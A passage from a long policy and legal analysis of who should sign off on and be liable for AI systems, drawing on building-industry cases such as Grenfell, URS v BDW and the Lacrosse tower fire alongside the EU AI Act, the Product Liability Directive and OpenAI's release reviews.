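- **Risk support and monitoring**, for staff who help those managers and keep track of what they do.
- **Risk assurance**, an independent check that the whole arrangement works.

The provider describes the allocation in its safety and security framework, and has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The duty to provide resources is valuable because a responsible person can't do much without them. But the commitment allocates continuing roles and does not require anyone to sign a declaration about a particular release. The European Commission also considers this the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying, so companies may reasonably read it differently.

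In its section on responsibility, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names two companies, one for California's law on frontier AI and one for the EU code, and gives oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The section names no individual, so a victim's lawyer would know which company to sue but not whom to ask why a model was released.

### OpenAI's reviews before release

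OpenAI has gone further in deciding when somebody must approve a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews are the closest AI equivalent of England's gateways, except that the company runs them itself.

The reviews are meant to rest on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as "an aspirational north star". The company doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

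Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This division of work is sensible, but it would be unfair to hold the advisers responsible for a release they had opposed.

OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. An architect's seal doesn't list such conditions. The college might have noticed its mistake if the architect had written next to the seal on the drawings, "this approval assumes no shelving heavier than a bookcase".

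OpenAI mostly sets the rule it measures its models against, sorting capabilities into tiers and deciding what each tier requires. Under California law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the framework deals with catastrophes, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and one tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide is far below that threshold.

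### Outside assessors

A company that signs off its own work has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Assessors can vouch only for what they were able to see, so restricted access limits what their sign-off can cover.

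What an outsider examines matters as much as how much access they have. Someone who checked only the software house's procedures could find that it had held every review on time and not ask whether cost was the right target.

| Arrangement | Who signs or decides | Document | Rule | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A named person for the provider, with no licence | Declaration of conformity | The Act, with most standards unfinished | Fines on the company, once the duties apply |
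| Code of practice | People in four kinds of role | Safety and security framework | A voluntary code | Fines on the company if it breaks the AI Act itself |
| OpenAI's reviews | The company's leadership | Written justification, with safety cases as the aim | Mostly the company's own risk tiers | Civil penalties on the company in California |

None of the three arrangements in the table includes a registered person, and their sanctions fall on companies, where Bryson thinks they belong. A fine on the company gives victims and regulators a defendant with money, but it does little to protect the career of an employee who refuses to approve a release.

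### Sharma's case for licensing AI engineers

Sharma wants to give engineers that protection. Under her proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States would need a licence, which would require training, proof of competence and compliance with technical and ethical standards. Engineers who broke the standards could lose their licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt because they don't sell a service to the public.

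Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. One review she cites examined 731 prediction models and found only a handful with adequate performance and a low risk of bias. Another examined 62 models that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. The causes included bad data and basic errors in training and testing. She argues that a licensed engineer would have hesitated to sell such a tool to a hospital.

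The licence is also meant to change the balance of power inside companies. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment, because the doctor could lose the right to practise. An AI engineer with a licence could refuse a dangerous release for the same reason, and could take the licence to another employer. Sharma would also have disciplinary tribunals hear complaints from people whose claims would fail in court.

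She draws directly on the Hyatt Regency case when discussing sign-off. A professional body could decide that whoever gives final approval to an AI product answers for all the work behind it, from choosing the data to "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

### Objections to a licence

Many people, including Choi, doubt that AI engineering has an agreed body of knowledge to examine anyone on. Sharma answers that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession rather than wait for one. Medicine began in a worse state. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Doctors still prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

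This is persuasive for basic methods. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows not to evaluate a model on its own training data, and that alone might have stopped some of the Covid tools. It is less persuasive for choosing a target, where the mistake usually concerns medicine or housing. Detailed standards would also take time to write. Sharma's example of a good standard, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, took thousands of experts six years, and AI methods could change several times in that period.

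The Hyatt ruling shows that the law can make one person answerable for work that many people did, but on a large team that person may not be able to understand all of it. A structural engineer who doubts a connection can recalculate it in an afternoon, whereas the person approving an AI product can't check a trained model this way and has to rely on colleagues' tests.

It is also unclear who would need the licence. Sharma leaves it to a licensing board to decide whether AI engineering includes compiling data or testing models. For requirements failures, omitting the people who choose the objective may matter more. If a sales manager at the software house agreed to rank repairs by cost, and licensed engineers then built the tool competently, the licence would not have covered the person who made the faulty decision.

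Sharma proposes a federal licence because AI crosses state borders, but a company could still avoid it by training its models in another country. The duty should therefore attach to the sale, as it does under the AI Act, so that any system offered in a country needs a signed declaration wherever its engineers live. Even then, a foreign provider might hire a local licence holder who barely knows the system to sign the papers.

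A profession can use licences to keep out competitors. Sharma concedes this and notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards often lack the money to discipline bad doctors. She suggests a well-funded board on which half the engineers do not practise, with an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the standards.

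A smaller reform would avoid many of these problems. Most architecture firms employ unlicensed people who draw under a licensed architect's supervision. A legislature could likewise license only the people who approve AI systems for dangerous uses. The board would have far fewer people to examine, and could test them on what their signature covers, including how to question a requirement.

### What a signatory could truthfully certify

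A signatory can honestly vouch only for what they are able to know. They can know quite a lot about the system's requirements, because people wrote them and can describe how, but much less about its behaviour. The table applies this to the repairs tool, with invented figures.

| Statement | Could anyone truthfully sign it? |
|---|---|
| We asked six repairs staff and two gas engineers which faults are urgent, and kept their answers. | Yes |
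| The head of repairs reviewed the ranking target on 4 May and accepted it in writing. | Yes |
| The tool is not for reports of gas, fire or electric shock, which go straight to a person. | Yes, if somebody has tested the rule that diverts them |
| This version put all 300 dangerous faults in our test at the top of the list. | Yes, for this version and this test |
| The requirements cover every danger to tenants. | No |
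| The tool will put every dangerous fault at the top of the list. | No |

The test result is weaker than it looks. If p is the true share of dangerous faults that the tool misses, the chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, and for large n it is close to:

p ≈ 3 / n

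With 300 tests, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the association receives 500 dangerous reports a year, the tool could miss five of them. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the software house would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

Even that calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of the reports tenants will send. If all 300 were written in English, the result gives little evidence about reports in other languages. General-purpose models are even harder to test this way, because nobody can randomly sample uses that customers haven't invented yet. OpenAI accepts part of this point when it treats a single round of capability tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do.

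Steel and concrete behave in well-understood ways, so a structural engineer can calculate the load a floor will carry, add a safety margin and sign. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model.

The supplier can still promise a result, as Højgaard did, but it should not present the promise as a fact that somebody has checked. England's wording is therefore the better model for AI. The signatory should declare what they did, who reviewed it and which uses they excluded, and report test results with the version and date. When the system changes, somebody has to decide whether the declaration still holds.

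### Signing unread

A person can sign off in seconds on documents that may take weeks to read. The project architect at Grenfell did not finish reading a single certificate. An AI company's safety file can easily be much longer, and a manager with a launch date has a strong incentive to rely on the summary.

The signatory should have to do something that requires understanding, since a longer file won't help. They could, for example, choose 20 cases, predict what the system should do with each, and compare their predictions with the results. This would take a morning for the repairs tool, and a signatory who picked even one gas fault that was cheap to repair would have seen it near the bottom of the list. The declaration should also state which documents the signatory read in full and which they took on trust.

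### Signing beyond one's competence

England's rules require designers to work only within their competence. AI companies will find this difficult, because one person rarely has all the knowledge needed to approve a system. A data scientist can confirm that the repairs tool predicts cost accurately, but can't judge whether cost is a safe guide to gas faults. A gas engineer can judge that, but not whether the test was large enough.

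Each specialist should therefore sign for their own part, and one person should sign for the whole. Without the overall signature, the company could repeat the defence in the Hyatt Regency case, that nobody responsible for a part was also responsible for how the parts connected. The overall signatory needs to check that the parts fit together and that nobody has left a question unanswered because it belonged to another department, but doesn't need to redo the specialists' work.

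Some checks are impossible for anyone to carry out. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it finds tumours that doctors can't see. If the hospital asks a doctor to confirm each finding from the same image, the doctor's signature is no evidence that the finding is correct. The doctor could honestly sign that they had ordered a biopsy, which would provide separate evidence.

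### Making a powerless reviewer carry the blame

The worst kind of sign-off names a person who could not have prevented the harm. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", because they absorb blame that belongs to the people who designed the system. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television programme, but she had no say in the pause before braking or in Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention for hours at a time.

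Social workers who use software to assess families are in a similar position. If they overrule the software and a child dies, people will ask why they ignored the data, but they are also responsible for any discrimination that results from following it.

Htin would change the law so that a deployer is negligent if it puts a person in charge of checking a system without designing the work around what people can do. One suggested design has the reviewer commit to a view first. A judge would write down their reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score, then explain any difference. Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised process for managing risk. This would make it harder for companies to blame the last person who touched the system.

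The simplest safeguard for a release is to require the signature of someone with the authority to stop it. If the chief executive goes ahead with a release against the safety team's advice, the chief executive should sign, and the team's objection should stay in the file. A reviewer who is asked to sign needs enough time, access to the test results and the people who wrote the requirements, and protection from dismissal for saying no. If the company won't provide these, the reviewer should decline to sign, and a court should give little weight to any signature obtained without them.

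## Setting stages and time limits for a system that keeps changing

A signed declaration describes a building or an AI system on one date. The building will be much the same a year later, so the architect's liability period can run from that date. By then, an AI provider may have replaced the model, and the customer may have started using the system for a different purpose.

### Why building liability starts on a date

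French law counts the time limits on liability from acceptance of the work. Under the Civil Code, as reproduced in Eyrolles' *Code civil Article 1792-6*, the client can accept the work with or without reservations. Either side can ask for acceptance, and a court can declare it if they disagree.

At acceptance, the client inspects the building and records any defects. Verspieren's *La réception de l'ouvrage*, an insurance broker's factsheet, explains that the client then loses any claim against the contractor for visible defects it did not record. A defect is visible if a client without special expertise could spot it, so a cracked window is visible, while a floor designed for the wrong load is hidden.

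Three periods start at acceptance:

- **One year.** The contractor must repair every defect that the client recorded at acceptance or reports in writing during the year. Normal wear and tear is excluded under French Business Law's *Article 1792-6*.
- **At least two years.** Separable equipment, such as heating and taps, must keep working. The minimum comes from vLex's *Article 1792-3, Code civil*.
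- **Ten years.** Builders and architects answer for the serious defects that decennial liability covers. French Business Law's *Article 1792-4-1 of the French Civil Code* then discharges them.

Most American states have a statute of repose for construction work, which sets a final deadline for suing, counted from substantial completion, the point when the owner can start using the building. An ordinary limitation period often starts when the claimant discovers the damage, but a period of repose can end before anyone knows about the defect. California allows ten years for hidden defects that damage property, while Tennessee allows four years for most claims.

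The library's archive floor sagged five years after opening. A college in France or California would have five years left to sue, while one in Tennessee would normally be too late. An English college would have about a year left on an ordinary contract, or seven if the parties had signed it as a deed.

A final date for claims is hard on the owner of a building with a slow defect, but without one, architects would have to keep every drawing forever, and courts would have to judge decisions made by people who had since died.

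Wrong requirements are nearly always hidden at acceptance, because the client checks the building against the specification and finds that they match. The health-care algorithm would have passed the same kind of check. If an AI contract borrows this acceptance step, acceptance should therefore not end claims over a wrong requirement merely because the customer had read it.

### URS v BDW and England's longer periods

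The Building Safety Act 2022 lengthened the time limits in England for claims over homes that are unfit to live in. Claims under the Defective Premises Act used to expire six years after completion. Cripps' *Building Safety Act 2022 changing the liability landscape*, a law firm's summary, gives the new limits as 15 years for dwellings completed after 28 June 2022 and 30 years for those completed before. The 30-year limit revived claims that had already expired.

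This change exposed the engineering consultancy URS to claims over old work. URS had designed the structure of two groups of tall blocks of flats for the developer BDW. According to the surveyors' body RICS, builders completed the London flats in about February 2008 and the Leicester flats in about October 2012. The old six-year periods would have ended in early 2014 and late 2018.

BDW discovered defects in the designs in late 2019, while checking its buildings after the Grenfell fire. It paid for repairs, although it no longer owned the flats, nobody had claimed against it, and the time limit for such claims had passed. In March 2020 it sued URS for negligence. After the law changed, it added a claim under the Defective Premises Act and another for a contribution to its costs.

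The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025) records that URS lost its appeal on all four grounds:

1. URS argued that BDW could not recover the cost of voluntary repairs. The court found no such rule. It also thought it strongly arguable that the repairs were not voluntary, because residents might have been hurt or killed without them.
2. The 30-year period also covers negligence and contribution claims that depend on the Defective Premises Act. Otherwise, residents could sue a developer over an old defect, but the developer could not pass the claim on to the designer.
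3. URS owed its duty under the Act to the developer that ordered the work, as well as to later owners.
4. BDW could claim a contribution without waiting for a resident to sue, because it had already compensated the residents by doing the repairs.

The court did not order URS to pay. A trial still had to decide questions such as whether BDW had acted reasonably.

A 30-year time limit running from completion of the London flats would end in about February 2038. The law firm Collyer Bristow accepts that horror at Grenfell explains such long periods, but warns that they raise fundamental issues about the balance between claimants and defendants. The objection is strongest when Parliament revives an expired claim, because the designer may already have destroyed its records. Still, URS's drawings described the same blocks that BDW was inspecting 11 years later, whereas an AI provider that had updated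 its system monthly for 11 years would first have to establish which of about 130 versions it was defending.

### Who changes an AI system after release

The repairs tool could change in at least four ways after the housing association accepts it.

| Change | Who makes it | Example | Does the original requirement still describe the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised requirement | The deployer, or both parties | The association also uses the ranking to decide which flats to renovate | No. Nobody wrote a requirement for renovation |
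| Model update | The provider | The laboratory's new model treats calm messages as less urgent | On paper, yes, but the old tests no longer prove that the tool meets it |
| Tuning or new prompts | The deployer | A manager adds an instruction to put complaints from councillors first | Only partly. The new instruction is also a requirement, and may conflict with the old ones |
| Different users | Often nobody in particular | The association takes over 900 homes for older people, who describe faults differently | Yes, but an assumption behind it may now be false |

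A change in users is the hardest kind of change to put a date on. Nobody edits the code or the prompt, so there is no new version number to mark when it happened. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification S is the same, but the assumptions D are no longer true.

A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores surgical patients' risk and another uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's provider recalibrates the scores to make them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has altered it, because its maker tested it with the old scores.

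### Buildings also change after handover

Architects could reply that none of this is new, since owners knock down walls, turn offices into flats and put heavy shelves in reading rooms. Under English law, turning an office block into flats is a "material change of use", so the building has to meet several parts of the Building Regulations again. But moving shelves into a reading room would probably not count, and a building's use can change in this way without any official noticing.

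The law on time limits also allows for later work. When someone returns to repair a home, the repairs can lead to a new claim under the Defective Premises Act, but Oxford Law Blogs reports that the new claim does not cover the original work. Refurbishment now has its own 15-year period. If a contractor replaces a block's cladding in 2030, it can be sued over that work until 2045, while the original architect's period still runs from the original completion date.

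This would work for an easily separated AI change, such as a new rule that sends every gas report to a person. It would work badly when a provider retrains a model, because retraining can alter any of the model's answers. Nobody can point to a part of the retrained model that stayed the same, whereas a surveyor can usually tell new cladding from an old floor.

AI systems can also change much more often than buildings. A building might have three major alterations in thirty years, and each usually involves drawings, permits and a contractor on site. An AI provider can alter every customer's system overnight, and monthly updates add up to 120 in ten years.

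### When the AI Act treats a changed system as new

The AI Act has a concept of "substantial modification", though no equivalent of a second building project. A substantial modification is a change to a high-risk system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Recital 128 of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

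Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the changed system needs a new conformity assessment even if the same deployer keeps using it. If someone other than the provider made the change, that person becomes the new provider.

Changes planned in advance do not count. A provider can describe in the original documentation how the system will keep learning, and assess those changes before release. CERRE points out that the provider can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A plan as vague as "performance may vary as the system learns" would cover almost any change. A better plan would set a measurable limit, such as the highest acceptable share of missed gas leaks, and require updates to stop if the system exceeds it.

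CERRE tries out the definition on a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the personnel department starts using it to choose staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis. That is probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The department retrains the system on the latest year of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings.
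- It uses the system for every job the company advertises.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model.

Any of these could change who gets an interview. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also reports companies' complaints that the definition is vague and creates uncertainty.

CERRE wants official guidance to leave routine updates outside the rule, so that companies are not discouraged from improving their systems. This would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the members that gave support or input to the series of papers, but the argument is reasonable. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden. Without such a check, a provider could rebuild a system in 24 small steps and never need a new assessment.

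The test is weakest for general-purpose systems, which have no first assessment to compare with. A company might give all its staff a chatbot, which the personnel department uses to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, and eventually to suggest a shortlist. At some point the chatbot becomes a recruitment tool without anyone deciding when.

### How the Product Liability Directive treats updates

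For compensation claims, the European Union's Product Liability Directive takes into account who controls the product after release. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It also controls changes that others make with its authorisation or consent.

A manufacturer's control over a product after release affects its liability in three ways. First, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, but it loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Second, courts consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, so they may expect more safety than was usual at release. Third, the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the scientific knowledge available throughout the period of control.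 If a provider still controlled its system in 2030 and could have learned then that cost was a poor measure of danger, it can't rely on what was known in 2027.

The directive sets two time limits. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The second limit ends the right to compensation ten years after release, unless the person has already started a case. This limit extends to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, as with a cancer caused by a radiation dose that software miscalculated.

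A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If product safety law has a test for substantial modification, the directive uses it. For a high-risk AI system, that is presumably the AI Act's test. Where no such test exists, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's risk assessment, and must also change the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. DataGuidance notes that an update or a system's continued learning can qualify.

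Someone who supplies a product or puts it into service after substantially modifying it outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part their modification did not affect. A deployer that added a separate payment screen could realistically use this defence, but one that retrained the model would find it much harder.

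### One system from 2027 to 2036

The repairs tool is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so a system that ranks emergency calls is a better test of all these rules. Suppose a company releases one in the EU on 15 January 2027, sells it to public and private ambulance services, and updates it every month.

On 1 June 2029, a private ambulance firm retrains its version on its own records, using the time crews spent at the scene as the measure of urgency. Crews leave the scene quickly with stroke patients to get them to hospital, so the retrained system learns to rank strokes low. On 10 September 2036, a stroke patient waits too long for an ambulance and suffers brain damage.

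The table shows when the right to sue would end. The last three rows apply building rules by analogy, because those rules do not cover AI.

| Rule | Provider | Ambulance firm |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, if the retraining was not substantial | 15 January 2037 | No claim under the directive |
| Directive, if it was substantial and the provider did not consent | 15 January 2037 for the original product | 1 June 2039 |
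| Directive, if it was substantial and the provider consented | 1 June 2039 | Probably no claim under the directive |
| French ten-year rule | 15 January 2037 | None, because the firm is the client |
| Ten-year American statute of repose | 15 January 2037 | 1 June 2039, for its own work |
| English 15-year rule for homes | 15 January 2042, and later for each update | 1 June 2044, for its own work |

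The directive's three-year limit would give the patient until September 2039 to sue. But the ten-year limit ends the claim against the provider only four months after the injury, unless the retraining restarted the ten-year period. A family dealing with brain damage could easily miss that deadline.

The provider's consent is therefore likely to be a major point of dispute. A provider that sold retraining as a feature has probably consented, while one whose contract banned it has not. Many providers will fall between these cases because they offer settings that make retraining possible but don't say whether customers should use them. The patient could also argue under the directive that the firm's modification gives them more time to sue the original provider.

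Suppose a routine monthly update in December 2036 caused an injury in February 2037. Unless the update was a substantial modification, the ten-year limit that began in January 2027 would already have expired, even though the provider had changed the system two months earlier. The patient could argue that the update was itself a product with its own ten-year limit, because the directive treats software as a product. The directive is so new that no court has decided this.

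Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a listed high-risk system released before 2 December 2027 has to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Further copies of the same type and model share the exemption. A provider therefore has a reason to release early and describe every later update as minor.

By retraining the system in 2029, the ambulance firm would probably end the exemption for its version and become the new provider. The original company also sells to public authorities, and systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

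These dates also depend on national law being ready. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Five days before that deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### Fresh sign-offs, continuing liability and change logs

A provider can deal with constant change by creating artificial stages. It freezes a version, somebody signs it off, and a new liability period starts. Everyone then has a date and a fixed system to argue about. However, this remedy takes the most work. If the signatory spends a morning checking 20 cases, as suggested for the repairs tool, monthly releases would take 120 mornings over ten years.

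EU guidance on product rules lets a manufacturer skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect, but this saves little testing when retraining might have changed any of a model's answers. Frequent sign-offs may also become a routine that nobody takes seriously. Urgent security fixes can't wait for a sign-off, so the provider needs an emergency route, which it may start using for ordinary updates. If the users change between stages, the change may go unnoticed until the next stage.

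Continuing liability avoids the need to define stages. The provider is liable for as long as it can update the system, which puts the cost on the party best able to repair a fault. This is simplest for an injured person but expensive for the provider, because its liability has no fixed end date. The provider will pass that cost on to customers.

Continuing liability could also encourage a provider to give up control. It might stop updating an old version that ambulance services still use, and argue that the services are responsible for any later problems. A law that bases liability on control should therefore require long notice before support ends. A provider might also lock the system's settings to prevent risky changes, which would stop a deployer from correcting a bad target.

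The cheapest remedy is to keep versioned requirements with a change log. Each entry records the date, who made the change, which requirement it affects and which tests they repeated. The entry for 1 June 2029 might read: "Replaced clinical urgency with time at scene. Approved by the operations director. Stroke cases not tested." From that entry, the patient's lawyer would see within minutes what changed, who approved it and what was not tested.

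But a log only provides evidence, which may be incomplete. It does not determine who pays or when liability ends. CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the contract has to require it. The log also needs a scheduled entry on who is using the system, because a change in users will not automatically create one.

The contract should also require both parties to keep their records for as long as an injured person can sue. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for automatic logs of what the system did is only six months. If the stroke patient's family consulted a lawyer a year after the injury, the record of how the system ranked the call might already be gone.

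The remedies work best together. The log should record every change, but only a new purpose, target or underlying model should require a fresh sign-off. There should also be a yearly check on whether the users have changed. The provider should stay liable for whatever it controls. Legislators could also borrow the English rule on later building work and give each update its own ten-year time limit, covering only what the update changed. The separate limit would help the patient injured in February 2037.

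Nobody can separate the old work from the new in a retrained model, so the ten years would have to restart for the whole model with each retraining. Providers will object that monthly retraining would keep them liable indefinitely. That is a heavy burden, but they decide how often to retrain, and their liability would end ten years after they stopped.

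## Dividing the loss among several parties

Several parties often have a chance to catch a wrong requirement, and an injured person may still be in time to sue all of them. The law has two main ways to divide the loss. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Under joint liability, the injured person can make any one wrongdoer pay the whole loss, and that wrongdoer must then recover the others' shares from them. The difference matters most when one wrongdoer has no money, because the injured person bears the unpaid share under proportionate liability, while the other wrongdoers bear it under joint liability.

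### The fire at the Lacrosse tower

On 24 November 2014 a cigarette started a fire on an eighth-floor balcony of the Lacrosse apartment tower in Melbourne. When the first fire crew arrived, six minutes after the alarm, the flames had climbed the outside wall to level 14. Six minutes later they reached the roof, above level 21. All of the roughly 400 residents escaped unhurt. In *Owners Corporation No.1 of PS613436T v L.U. Simon Builders Pty Ltd* (2019), the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal, which hears the state's home-building disputes, decided who should pay.

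The fire had spread through the wall panels, which were made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic. The tower had about 4,000 square metres of these panels, although the Building Code of Australia required non-combustible outer walls on a block this tall. The builder, L.U. Simon, had used a type of panel the specification allowed, so this was largely a requirements failure.

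The architects, Elenberg Fraser, were responsible for the specification, which asked for panels "indicative to Alucobond", the best-known brand. A brochure from about 2009 offered Alucobond with a plain polyethylene core, a mineral-filled core that was hard to ignite, or a non-combustible core. Callum Fraser, a director of the firm, testified that he knew polyethylene was combustible and that the builder should have chosen the mineral-filled version. But the specification did not say which core to use, and there was no evidence that anyone had passed Fraser's view on to David Palmer, who became project architect in 2010.

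In May 2011 the builder, L.U. Simon, sent Palmer a sample of a similar panel called Alucobest. Palmer accepted the colour and asked whether the panel met the specification's warranty and other requirements. The builder replied that it had a 15-year warranty, and Palmer signed the approval the same day. He did not know that Alucobond panels contained polyethylene.

Elenberg Fraser argued that the brand name described only the look of the panels, and that the builder had to find a version that complied with the code. VCAT rejected both arguments. The architects had agreed to be head design consultant and had a contractual duty to take care that the design complied. According to Carter Newell's *Building consultants largely unsuccessful in Lacrosse appeal*, the Victorian Court of Appeal agreed that an architect can't specify a product and then disclaim responsibility because the builder had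 the final say.

### Why a careful builder had to pay

The flat owners relied on warranties that Victorian law adds to every contract for building homes. The builder, L.U. Simon, had in effect promised that the materials were suitable, that the work complied with the law and that the building was fit for its purpose. These promises also protect later owners, and a builder that breaks them is liable even if it took care. L.U. Simon offered no real argument against this claim.

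VCAT found that L.U. Simon had not been careless, although several consultants argued that it had. The builder did not know about the fire risk, had followed the specification, had obtained approval for the sample, and had hired specialists to cover gaps in its expertise.

Unusually, the owners argued that L.U. Simon, the builder they were suing, had been careful, because a finding of carelessness might have allowed it to pay only a proportionate share of the loss. The owners would then have had to collect the rest from the consultants.

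The builder, L.U. Simon, could recover from the architect, the building surveyor and the fire engineer through their contracts. The developer had originally hired all three and later transferred their contracts to L.U. Simon. Each contract required reasonable care, and the tribunal found that each firm had failed to exercise it.

Victoria's proportionate liability law applies to claims arising from a failure to take reasonable care. It therefore covered the builder's claims against the consultants but not the owners' warranty claim against the builder. The Court of Appeal upheld this distinction in March 2021, but MTECC's *Tanah Merah Vic Pty Ltd v Owners’ Corporation No 1 of PS631436T* cites two later decisions that suggest the court did not settle when a claim can be apportioned.

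### What earned each party its share

VCAT compared the parties' culpability, meaning how far each had fallen below the standard of reasonable care, and their causal potency, meaning how much each party's conduct had contributed to the damage. A party's wealth and any remorse it shows are irrelevant.

The fire engineer, Thomas Nicolas, received the largest share, 39%. It was the only firm on the project that knew panels with a polyethylene core broke the code. Its contract required a full fire engineering assessment, yet its report described the outer walls as precast panels and did not mention the aluminium ones. The tribunal thought an email or a comment at a design meeting would have been enough warning.

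The tribunal assigned 33% of the loss to the building surveyor, Gardner Group. Its job was to check that the design complied with the code, and the builder relied on the permit it issued in 2011. Gardner Group had misread an exception in the code and relied on a history of similar approvals, without asking the fire engineer. Other surveyors testified that they read the code the same way. The tribunal found this common opinion unreasonable and said that experienced people had been "beguiled by a longstanding and widespread (but flawed) practice".

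The tribunal assigned the architect 25% of the loss. The architect's design broke the code, and Fraser's failure to act on his own concerns added to its responsibility. But the tribunal expected a careful surveyor or fire engineer to catch the mistake, so it held the architect less responsible than either of them.

The tribunal attributed 3% of the loss to the smoker for leaving a cigarette in a plastic container on a wooden table. He had heard it hiss and thought it was out. The tribunal did not hold him responsible for the damage the panels caused. It had too little evidence to calculate what a fire confined to the balcony would have cost, so it chose a percentage it considered a generous estimate.

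The surveyor won one point on appeal. The tribunal had blamed it partly for not querying the fire engineer's description of the walls. Kennedys' *The Victorian Court of Appeal reapportions the contractors' responsibility for combustible cladding* explains that the fire engineer already knew about the aluminium panels, so a query would have changed nothing. The surveyor asked the court to reduce its share to 22%, below the architect's share. In May 2021 the court reassessed all the shares and gave the surveyor 30% and the fire engineer 42%. It still thought the surveyor bore "a not insignificantly greater responsibility than the architect" (Holding Redlich, 2021).

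### What each party had to pay

The tribunal awarded the owners A$5,748,233.28, mostly for repairs, with about A$700,000 for higher insurance premiums. At least A$6.8 million in other claims remained open, mainly for replacing panels that had not burned. The payments below were calculated by applying each set of shares to the 2019 award.

| Party | 2019 share | Payment | 2021 share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
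| Fire engineer | 39% | A$2,241,811 | 42% | A$2,414,258 |
| Building surveyor | 33% | A$1,896,917 | 30% | A$1,724,470 |
| Architect | 25% | A$1,437,058 | 25% | A$1,437,058 |
| Smoker | 3% | A$172,447 | 3% | A$172,447 |

The builder, L.U. Simon, first owed the owners the full award, and the consultants then had to reimburse it for 97%. L.U. Simon had to bear the smoker's 3% because he took no part in the case and nobody asked for judgment against him.

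### If the fire engineer could not pay

Suppose the fire engineer had become insolvent and had no insurance, and the smoker had again paid nothing. Under the 2021 shares, 45% of the award, or A$2,586,705, would be missing.

Under proportionate liability, the surveyor and the architect still owe the builder only their own shares, and the builder carries the gap. Under joint liability, the builder can demand the whole award from either of them. If those two then divide the loss in proportion to their shares, each one pays:

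payment = L × s / S

L is the whole loss, s is the firm's own share, and S is the total share of the firms that can pay, here 30% + 25% = 55%.

| Who carries the loss | Proportionate liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A$2,586,705 | Nothing |
| Building surveyor | A$1,724,470 | A$3,135,400 |
| Architect | A$1,437,058 | A$2,612,833 |

Joint liability would cost the architect 82% more for the same conduct. This is the usual objection to the rule, and it is serious for a firm with a small share and good insurance, because claimants will pursue that firm first. The usual reply is that somebody has to cover the shortfall, and a firm that helped cause the damage is a better choice than one that took care.

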